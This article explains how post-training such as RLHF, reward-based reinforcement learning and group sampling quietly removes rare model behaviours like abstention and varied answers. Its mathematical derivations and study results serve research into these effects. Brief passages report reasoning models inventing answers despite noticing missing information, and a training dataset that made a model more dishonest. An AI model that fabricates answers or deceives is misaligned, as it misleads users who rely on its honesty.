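# How training removes rare behaviours from language models without anyone intending it

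## What does it mean for training to remove a behaviour nobody chose to remove?

Developers train a large language model in several rounds. Early rounds teach it to predict text. Later ones turn it into an assistant, raise its scores at mathematics or coding, and shrink it so that it costs less to run. Developers measure only some of the resulting changes, so a behaviour that users value can fade without anyone deciding that it should. It is easy to lose behaviours this way if a model shows them only occasionally, such as admitting that it doesn't know the answer, refusing a request, finding an unusual solution, expressing a minority viewpoint, or writing in an uncommon style.

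Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) documented one such case in *AbstentionBench*. They took problems from standard mathematics and science tests, deleted everything before the final question, and gave what remained to several models. One school arithmetic problem became "How many bolts in total does it take?" A good response would be to ask what the bolts are for. The model s1.1 answered 1,000,000, saying that the Golden Gate Bridge uses over a million bolts.

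The developers of s1.1 made it by training Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct further, to reason at length before answering. In the study's main comparison, Qwen had the best average record for abstention, which means declining to answer because the question cannot be answered or the model does not know. Given a passage on the University of Chicago's festivals and asked what the university holds in February, Qwen replied that the passage named no such event. The extra training raised accuracy on reasoning problems, which was the measure s1.1's developers had chosen, but it lowered abstention by an average of 24% across s1.1 and a second reasoning model.

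### A model as a probability distribution

For any prompt x, a model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible answer y. It generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each request draws one answer from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

A behaviour is a set of answers, B, such as all the answers that decline the question. Its probability on a prompt x is the sum of p(y | x), the probability of answer y given that prompt, over the answers in B. If that sum is 2%, a user who sends the prompt fifty times will see the behaviour about once. A minority behaviour is anything a model does on a small share of prompts or samples, whether or not anyone wants it. The probabilities for a prompt always add up to 1, so when training makes one answer more likely, it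 must make others less likely. Rewarding confident answers can therefore make hesitant ones rarer, even if the developer never decided to discourage hesitation.

### The steps that change the distribution

A base model is trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of how such a model behaves. The base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an internet gambling law and, later, a description of the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

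Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, accounts for the difference. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce chosen example answers, token by token. Preference training comes next, and it works on whole answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual data: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer y a numerical score r(x, y). In the common Bradley–Terry form, the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

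P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. Developers normally add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the assistant's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model this stage started from. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the same pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

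In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is right. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) used a typical reward for solvable mathematics problems, giving 1 for the correct result and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained an open family of models with SFT first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

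Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often as part of another stage, such as SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Pruning and quantization shrink a finished model. Pruning deletes some of its weights (the numbers set by training), and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, for instance, leaves 16 possible values for each stored number. Both steps change the weights and can therefore shift the probabilities, though neither is meant to teach the model anything.

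### Four kinds of loss

People who complain that a model "no longer does" something may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different test.

After training, a model's answers to a single prompt may be more alike than before. Researchers call this diversity collapse, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) describes limited variety as one of the central failures of current models. To detect it, a tester has to send the same prompt many times and compare the replies.

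A disposition may have become rarer across prompts, as in s1.1, where the share of unanswerable questions the model declined went down over a large set. This is separate from how much a model's responses to a single prompt vary. A model that declines every unanswerable question in the same words, and answers all other questions, still has the disposition in full, even though its responses to each unanswerable question don't vary.

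Training may have changed only the model's default, in which case an instruction can bring the behaviour back. Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's question. It told them to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often. This helps developers who write system prompts, but it helps users less if they don't know to ask for the behaviour. Instructions can also fail. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry or steer it back towards rhyme. These models have lost steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a specified view or manner when told to.

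The last of the four possibilities is that the ability no longer exists, so no prompt will recover it. This is the hardest to establish, because a tester can only report which attempts failed, and a changed answer is weak evidence that the ability is gone. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether statements containing a negation were true, the internal states again held the information, but post-training improved the answers. A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model could ever use it.

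One problem given to s1.1 asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding, but the ladder's length had been deleted. In its reasoning, s1.1 noted several times that the length was missing, tried out some lengths, and then chose one of the four options. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found this to be common. On unanswerable questions, the first quarter or so of a model's reasoning was enough to identify what was missing, and the rest was largely redundant. In these cases, training seems to have left models able to detect missing information but made them less likely to decline to answer when they detect it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores detection and declining separately.

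### Intended and unintended loss

Post-training is supposed to narrow what a model does. The base model's output, which wandered from George W. Bush to the calendar, was more varied, but few users would prefer it. *Sampling More, Getting Less* treats variety as meaningful only where it widens the range of valid and useful answers, which seems right. A writer may want ten different openings for a short story, but a sum has only one correct answer.

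A drop in a behaviour is an unintended loss if the developer neither aimed for it nor knowingly accepted it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset for teaching business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 was found, after the model's release, to have increased dishonesty, so the loss of honesty was unintended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports much better honesty when the model works as an agent, but somewhat weaker resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks Anthropic probably caused this drop by removing training on such attacks to avoid the dishonesty. Whatever the cause, Anthropic knowingly accepted the loss, because it measured the drop and released the model after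 judging that its other safeguards closed the gap in practice.

A single training run can remove some behaviours deliberately and others unintentionally. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model trained to forget material about Harry Potter. The forgetting was deliberate, but the model also became slightly vaguer and less accurate when completing sentences about unrelated people and things. Testing a model can show that a behaviour has declined, but not whether anyone intended the decline, because that depends on what the developer knew and wanted.

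### Why an average score conceals the loss

Suppose that a behaviour is the right response on a share w of the prompts in a test, that the model's average score on those prompts is B, and that its average on the rest is A. The overall score is

S = (1 − w) × A + w × B.

If the behaviour disappears completely, B falls from at most 1 to 0, and S falls by at most w. For a behaviour called for on 1% of prompts, this lowers S by at most one percentage point, and a gain of about one point on the other prompts cancels it. In a test of 1,000 questions, 10 of them unanswerable, an old model might get 693 of the 990 ordinary questions right and decline to answer the 10 unanswerable ones, for a score of 70.3%. A new model that gets 723 ordinary questions right and invents an answer to all 10 unanswerable ones scores 72.3%, and its developers would report an improvement of two points. Many tests contain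 no unanswerable questions, so w is zero and losing the behaviour does not change the score.

Real upgrades contain such offsetting changes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test items to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fifty times each. They counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate had fallen by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 the average rose on all three benchmarks:

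| Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |

Chance does not explain the losses. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, no items appeared to change in at least 95% of the runs. However, their items are ordinary test questions, so the study shows that averages hide losses in general, but not that minority behaviours suffer most. Some of the losses also come from formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under marking that allowed differences in layout.

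A developer might hope to do better by comparing the two models' whole distributions of text. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for a different type of language model, includes a formula that shows the difficulty. Let the old model's output P be a mixture, with a share ε of some rare kind of text R and the remainder Q, and let the new model produce only Q. For a standard family of distances D based on averaged features of the text,

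D²(P, Q) = ε² × D²(R, Q).

When ε is 1%, the squared distance is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the old model had produced only R. Rare behaviours therefore have to be measured separately.

### Why scores for single answers miss a loss of variety

A single answer can show whether a model declines an unanswerable question, provided that the test includes the question and marks it properly, but it cannot show a loss of variety. Suppose one model solves a geometry problem by algebra half the time and by a drawing the other half, and its successor always uses algebra. If every solution is correct, both models score 100%, however many geometry problems the test includes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, where a collapsed model's outputs are good on the dimensions that the developer scores, so no quality measure applied to one output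 at a time will detect the collapse. Casual use will not reveal it either. *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that the problem persists because the typical answer improves and the sameness shows only across a large body of text.

Detecting the removal takes at least two answers to the same prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proposes drawing two correct answers and measuring the probability that they use different methods. For the model that splits evenly between algebra and drawing, that probability is 0.5. At 95% algebra it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 0.1, and at 100% it is zero. Accuracy is perfect in all three cases. Counting the distinct correct solutions in a batch of samples is less reliable, because a model that is right more often can produce a higher count even as its solutions grow more alike. In the paper's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and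 Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, neither accuracy nor size reliably predicted how varied the correct solutions were.

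## Why does reward training turn a small preference into a near certainty?

RLHF pulls a model in two directions: towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and back towards the reference model. For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, q(y) the reference model's probability of the same answer, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

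J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / q(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree on every probability, and it grows as the new model moves probability onto answers that the reference model seldom gave. β sets the price of moving.

### The distribution that training aims at

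To find the best possible π, define a new distribution

G(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log G(y) − β log q(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in q and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / G(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from G, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals G. Z doesn't depend on π, so G is the only optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

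For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out of the comparison:

G(a) / G(b) = (q(a) / q(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

The first factor is the reference model's ratio. The second depends on the difference in reward divided by β, which is usually far below 1, so small differences become large.

### How 55% becomes 88%

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how this affects disagreement among raters. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer a to answer b. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits their choices exactly has r(a) − r(b) = log(p / (1 − p)). The optimal probability of a is then proportional to q(a) × p^(1/β), and that of b to q(b) × (1 − p)^(1/β).

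Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer answer a, the odds are 4 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they become 4^10, or about a million to one. The table gives the optimal probability of answer a when the reference model assigns both answers equal probability.

| Raters who prefer a | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
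|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 99.9999998% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | all but about 1 in 10^60 |

The same thing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal model recommends the minimum wage about 99.996% of the time. This can happen without anyone taking a side in the dispute, unlike when a developer deliberately trains a model towards one view.

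Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to style. They expect the optimal model to choose one of two synonyms nearly always, even when people only slightly prefer it. The table supports this at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 a 51% preference grows only to 60%, so the claim holds only if the penalty is weak enough.

All these figures assume perfect training, run to its end point, on a reward model that has learned the raters' shares exactly. Real runs stop earlier. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) accept that stopping early weakens the effect, but point out that training still moves the model towards a distorted target.

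### What the reference model adds

Xiao and colleagues also found a distortion that remains when β = 1 and the reward model is perfect. Suppose a model is asked to suggest a drink, and 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea. If the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea, the optimal odds of coffee to tea are 9 × (7/3), or 21 to 1, which gives coffee a share of about 95%. If the reference model instead suggests tea nine times as often as coffee, coffee's share is only about 21%, although most raters prefer it. The trained model matches the raters only if the reference model suggested both drinks equally often.

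In the extreme case, the reference model gives one of the two answers almost no probability, and that answer stays very unlikely after training at this strength. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models' relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. Length may explain part of this, because longer texts have much lower probabilities. The pairs also compared exact wordings, and a viewpoint can be worded in countless ways, so a very uneven pair doesn't show that the model has stopped expressing the view.

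The reference ratio matters most when rewards are equal, as they are for any two correct answers in RLVR. The exponential factor is then exp(0), which is 1, so the optimal ratio is q(a) / q(b). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this holds for any value of β. If a model wrote 19 algebraic solutions for every solution by drawing, the optimum keeps the proportion at 19 to 1. Both kinds may become more common as wrong answers disappear, but weakening the penalty will not make drawing more common relative to algebra.

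GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their starting ratio. Training on a limited number of samples can cause this kind of extra loss.

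### Why collapse is the correct solution

A model trained with unlimited computing power, perfect data and a flawless optimiser would arrive at G. Under common settings, G puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, so GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as the natural consequence of solving the problem correctly. They say that β = 0.001 is a common choice. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other under G.

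*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. This is compatible with near certainty, because the remaining probability can be tiny. For G it is one in 10^43, so no user will ever see the answer.

Researchers also disagree about which term of the objective causes the problem. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), blame the goal of maximising average reward and say that the penalty only counteracts it. Sinha and colleagues have the stronger case on the sharpening, because without any penalty the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring answer, and a 51% preference becomes 100%. The penalty causes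 the other distortion, the skew inherited from the reference model.

Tuning β can balance two good answers, but only within a narrow range of values. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and the other has a reward of 1.0 but a reference probability about 6.7 times lower. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.132. At 0.15 the more common answer is slightly more likely, and at 0.10 the higher-reward answer is. At 0.01 the higher-reward answer is about ten billion times as likely. A real prompt has many good answers, and no single β can balance them all.

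Another common suggestion is to reverse the KL divergence. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the answers of the model in training. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it charges heavily when the new model drops something the reference model used to say. Textbooks describe reverse KL as seeking a single peak and forward KL as covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where the fitted distribution is too simple, such as one bell curve that has to stand in for two separate peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence, so what matters is the target, and with a forward penalty the target is

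β × q(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their reference ratio here too.

When rewards differ, replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one softens the result. For two answers that start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, with β = 0.001, the forward target gives the worse one a probability of about 0.5%, compared with one part in 10^43 under reverse KL. This leaves room for the view that the choice of divergence matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have overlooked alternatives to reverse KL as a way of preserving multi-attempt performance in RLVR. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes lost diversity to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few regions of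 the target. Since real training never quite reaches its optimum, the path it takes could also affect the result. But a forward penalty still gives a rare answer no advantage over an equally rewarded common one.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Outside mathematics, two equally good answers seldom get exactly equal rewards, because people's ratings depend on more than quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

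r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log q(y) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, q(y) is its probability under a base model, serving as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

To test whether α is above zero, the study used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, and both results were very unlikely to be due to chance. However, equally correct answers may still differ in clarity. If typical text is also easier to follow, some of the measured bias may be reasonable judgement.

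Putting the biased reward into the optimum raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 6.7, so if one of two equally good jokes starts out twice as likely as the other, it ends up about 100 times as likely. This figure is a rough guide, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, and the formula applies to whole answers. Even so, a mild preference for familiar text in the reward widens the ratio, which would have stayed at two to one if both jokes had received equal rewards.

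Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Five direct requests for a joke about coffee produced the same joke each time. In their alternative, verbalized sampling, the user asks for five responses at once, with a probability for each. They argue that the most typical reply to such a request is a distribution of answers close to the one the model learned from its original training text. When they asked directly for the name of a US state, the model said California 95% of the time. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities it listed were close to how often each state's name appears in a large body of training text.

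In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct prompting. The score measures how far apart a model's answers to the same request are in meaning, on a scale where 100 is the maximum:

| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

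Asking for several answers at once produces much of the gain in variety, and nearly all of it for jokes. Human raters saw the same pattern. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they gave pairs of jokes 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered writing quality somewhat, mostly in the smaller models, but a version that also asked the model to think step by step avoided this in the larger ones.

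### Changing the objective

A prompt helps only the people who use it. The alternative is to change the training target, and proposals differ on what the new target should be. For creative work and mathematics, a developer might want every good answer to be about equally likely. For matters of opinion, they might want the model's answers to match the proportions among raters.

GX-Chen and colleagues pursue the first aim with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards and leaves the rest of the training algorithm alone. In each batch of sampled answers, MARA finds those whose reward is above a threshold. Among these it picks as its anchor, z, the one that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

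r(z) + β × (log q(z) − log q(y)).

Rarer answers get a larger bonus. In the formula for G, the bonus cancels q(y) exactly, so all the good answers end up with the same probability. When the task was to output 1 or 2, the model in many MARA runs learned to produce the two numbers about equally often while keeping to the required format.

The results on realistic tasks are more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on real chat requests and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to creative questions. The untrained model averaged 4.01, and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms lowered this to 3.96 and 3.88. MARA raised it to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. But MARA did no better than the standard algorithms on a measure of difference in meaning, and all the trained models scored below the untrained one. MARA also treats everything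 above the threshold as equally good, so it depends on the reward being reliable there. It also can't boost an answer that never appears in a batch.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the probability that the model currently gives the outcome. The target is then proportional to reward, so an outcome worth 0.9 should end up nine-tenths as likely as one worth 1.0. Their method doesn't work with algorithms such as PPO that train a separate model, called a critic, to predict rewards. For outcomes that vary continuously, *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by how densely the outcomes in a batch cluster around that outcome. The paper reports more varied pictures from image-generation prompts.

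GX-Chen and colleagues tested their method, MARA, on designing drug molecules, and Sinha and colleagues did the same with theirs. Both compared their methods with the same standard algorithm, REINVENT. On one task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 5,433 to 5,635, and Sinha and colleagues report a rise from 1 to 1,478. The baselines are too far apart for these results to show which method is better.

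Xiao and colleagues pursued the second aim, matching the raters. They asked what penalty would make the optimal probability of each answer equal the share of raters the reward model expects to choose it, which is proportional to exp(r(y)). Solving the differential equation gave −log π(y), up to terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the model's answers, this is entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The reference model no longer appears in the objective.

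In practice, that worked very badly for the smaller model, OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is token by token, rose to 2,343, against about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Almost all possible token strings are gibberish, and the reward model's scores mean little on gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new penalty only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This version reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

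The repair also has drawbacks. In the Llama run that produced the 29% figure, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the model matched raters more closely without producing more varied text. The cutoff is also a problem for minority behaviours, because it treats an answer that the reference model rarely gives the same way as gibberish.

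Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference model but separates the two jobs that the KL penalty does at once. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes things the reference model finds unlikely, minus the model's own entropy. Ordinary training gives both parts the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, α (unrelated to the α of typicality bias). The optimal probability of answer a becomes proportional to

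q(a)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With α = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a response that 80% of raters prefer gets an 80% probability. The best results came from settings in between, which can still leave the less preferred response with very little probability. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, a ratio that Slocum and colleagues use to illustrate the method, a 55% preference becomes a 73% probability, but an 80% preference still becomes 99.9%.

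The usual way to get more varied output from a finished model is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities of each next token. Raising it too far produces nonsense, because one badly chosen token can spoil a sentence. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than temperature did on all nine combinations of measures tested. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it beat ordinary DPO by 10%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. It also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions a better guide to whether it was right. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since putting most of the probability on the most likely solution works well when that solution is usually correct.

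Quality also fell when α was high, and Slocum and colleagues suggest a reason that supports some sharpening. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their preference data, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. If an answer is plainly better and a fifth of raters pick the other one by mistake, turning 80% into 99.9999% corrects their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. But if that fifth hold a different view, the same change removes it. The preference share is 80% in both cases, so a developer who wants to keep the disagreement and discard the errors needs more information than the comparisons contain, such as whether the same rater would make the same choice again.

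## Why do rare behaviours vanish even when they earn full reward?

GX-Chen and colleagues' small Qwen model settled on a single number even though 1 and 2 earned the same reward. The way training proceeds can explain this, but the KL-regularised optimum can't. Training uses a few samples per prompt because no algorithm can sum over every possible answer, and those samples usually don't include a rare answer.

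### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the common method for RLVR. For each prompt the model writes a group of N answers, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each one a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Answer i then receives an advantage

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is its reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

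Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain in four steps how rare correct answers are lost. They leave out the KL penalty, so nothing penalises the model for moving away from its starting proportions.

The training objective is the total probability of a correct answer. A model that always uses one correct method reaches the maximum of 1, and so does a model that divides its attempts equally among ten correct methods. Dropping nine of the ten and always using the one that remains therefore does not lower the objective.

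Sampling then favours answers that are already common. An answer with probability π appears Nπ times on average in a group of N samples. With N = 8, a method the model uses on 30% of attempts appears an average of 2.4 times per group, while one it uses on 2% appears in about one group in seven.

Those counts feed into the update. All correct answers in a group have the same advantage, A, so the total push towards a method is A times the number of its appearances. For two correct methods a and b, the expected change in log(π(a) / π(b)) is

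c × A × N × (π(a) − π(b)),

where c depends on the learning rate. The change is positive whenever a is the more common method, and it grows as the gap widens.

Lastly, the rare method becomes too unlikely to be sampled reliably. If its probability is π, the chance that it appears in a group of N answers is 1 − (1 − π)^N, which is close to Nπ when π is far below 1/N. When it doesn't appear, training can't reinforce it, and its share shrinks as the probabilities of other correct answers rise. In Lochab and colleagues' own language-model runs, training visited each problem twice and drew eight answers each time, so a method with a steady 1% probability on a problem had only a 15% chance of appearing even once.

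A rare method can still recover if the model happens to sample it, and because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, success with the method on one problem may make the model more likely to use it on another. Lochab and colleagues are therefore putting it a little too strongly when they call the loss irreversible.

### A toy model with three correct outputs

Lochab and colleagues built a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, to watch the whole distribution during training. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with five runs for each of three starting ratios among the correct outputs.

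When three correct outputs started with probabilities in a ratio of 4:2:1, the most common one took over in all five runs. The same happened at 1.5:1.2:1, where the most common output started with only 41% of the correct probability. When the three started exactly equal, every run still collapsed to a single output. One output took over in three runs, and the other two took over in one run each. Total accuracy stayed high throughout.

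When behaviours start out equal, chance can create the first imbalance, but it isn't needed if an imbalance already exists. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives essentially the same feedback for a model trained with exact averages and no sampling noise, where a small initial imbalance is enough to start it.

### Why medium-sized groups do the most damage

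In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) show that the damage first rises as the group size N grows, even though larger groups catch more rare answers. They calculate the probability of a tail miss, which occurs when an update changes the model but the group contains no example of some rare correct method.

Let μ be the model's overall chance of a correct answer on a prompt, and let τ be the chance that it answers correctly by the rare method. The probability that N samples all miss the method is (1 − τ)^N. Some of those groups cause no update, because every answer is correct by other methods, with probability (μ − τ)^N, or because every answer is wrong, with probability (1 − μ)^N. Subtracting both gives

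P(tail miss) = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

For a model that solves a problem 60% of the time and uses the rare method 2% of the time, μ = 0.6 and τ = 0.02:

| Group size N | Chance of any update | Chance of a tail miss | Share of updates that miss the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 97% |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 85% |
| 32 | above 0.99 | 0.52 | 52% |
| 128 | above 0.99 | 0.08 | 8% |

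A group of two almost never contains the rare method, but about half of such groups cause no update, so the model changes slowly. A group of 128 nearly always causes an update and usually includes the method. Groups of about eight often cause an update but often miss the method. In this example, the chance of an update that misses the method is highest at N = 7, and this peak would move with different values of μ and τ.

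Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, N = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, N = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
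| GRPO, N = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, N = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, N = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Plyusov and colleagues also collected correct solutions to which the base model assigned low probability, and measured how much that probability fell in each trained model. The drop was smallest at N = 2, largest at N = 8, and intermediate at N = 32. This measurement addresses the question more directly than pass@256 because it tracks particular rare solutions. But it comes from one sweep on one model, and they don't claim that their formula predicts which group size will be worst in real training.

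### The comparison with genetic drift

Biologists have a well-developed theory of how rare things disappear by chance. In genetic drift, an allele (a version of a gene) can become more or less common simply because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. *Structural Drift* (2010) describes the standard Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before, without selection or mutation. The allele's share of the population changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, after which it can't change again.

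*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies this to models that learn from text written by earlier models. A rare phrase's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but rare phrases are the most likely to be lost. If new text completely replaces the old, a phrase that happens to be missing from one sample is gone permanently.

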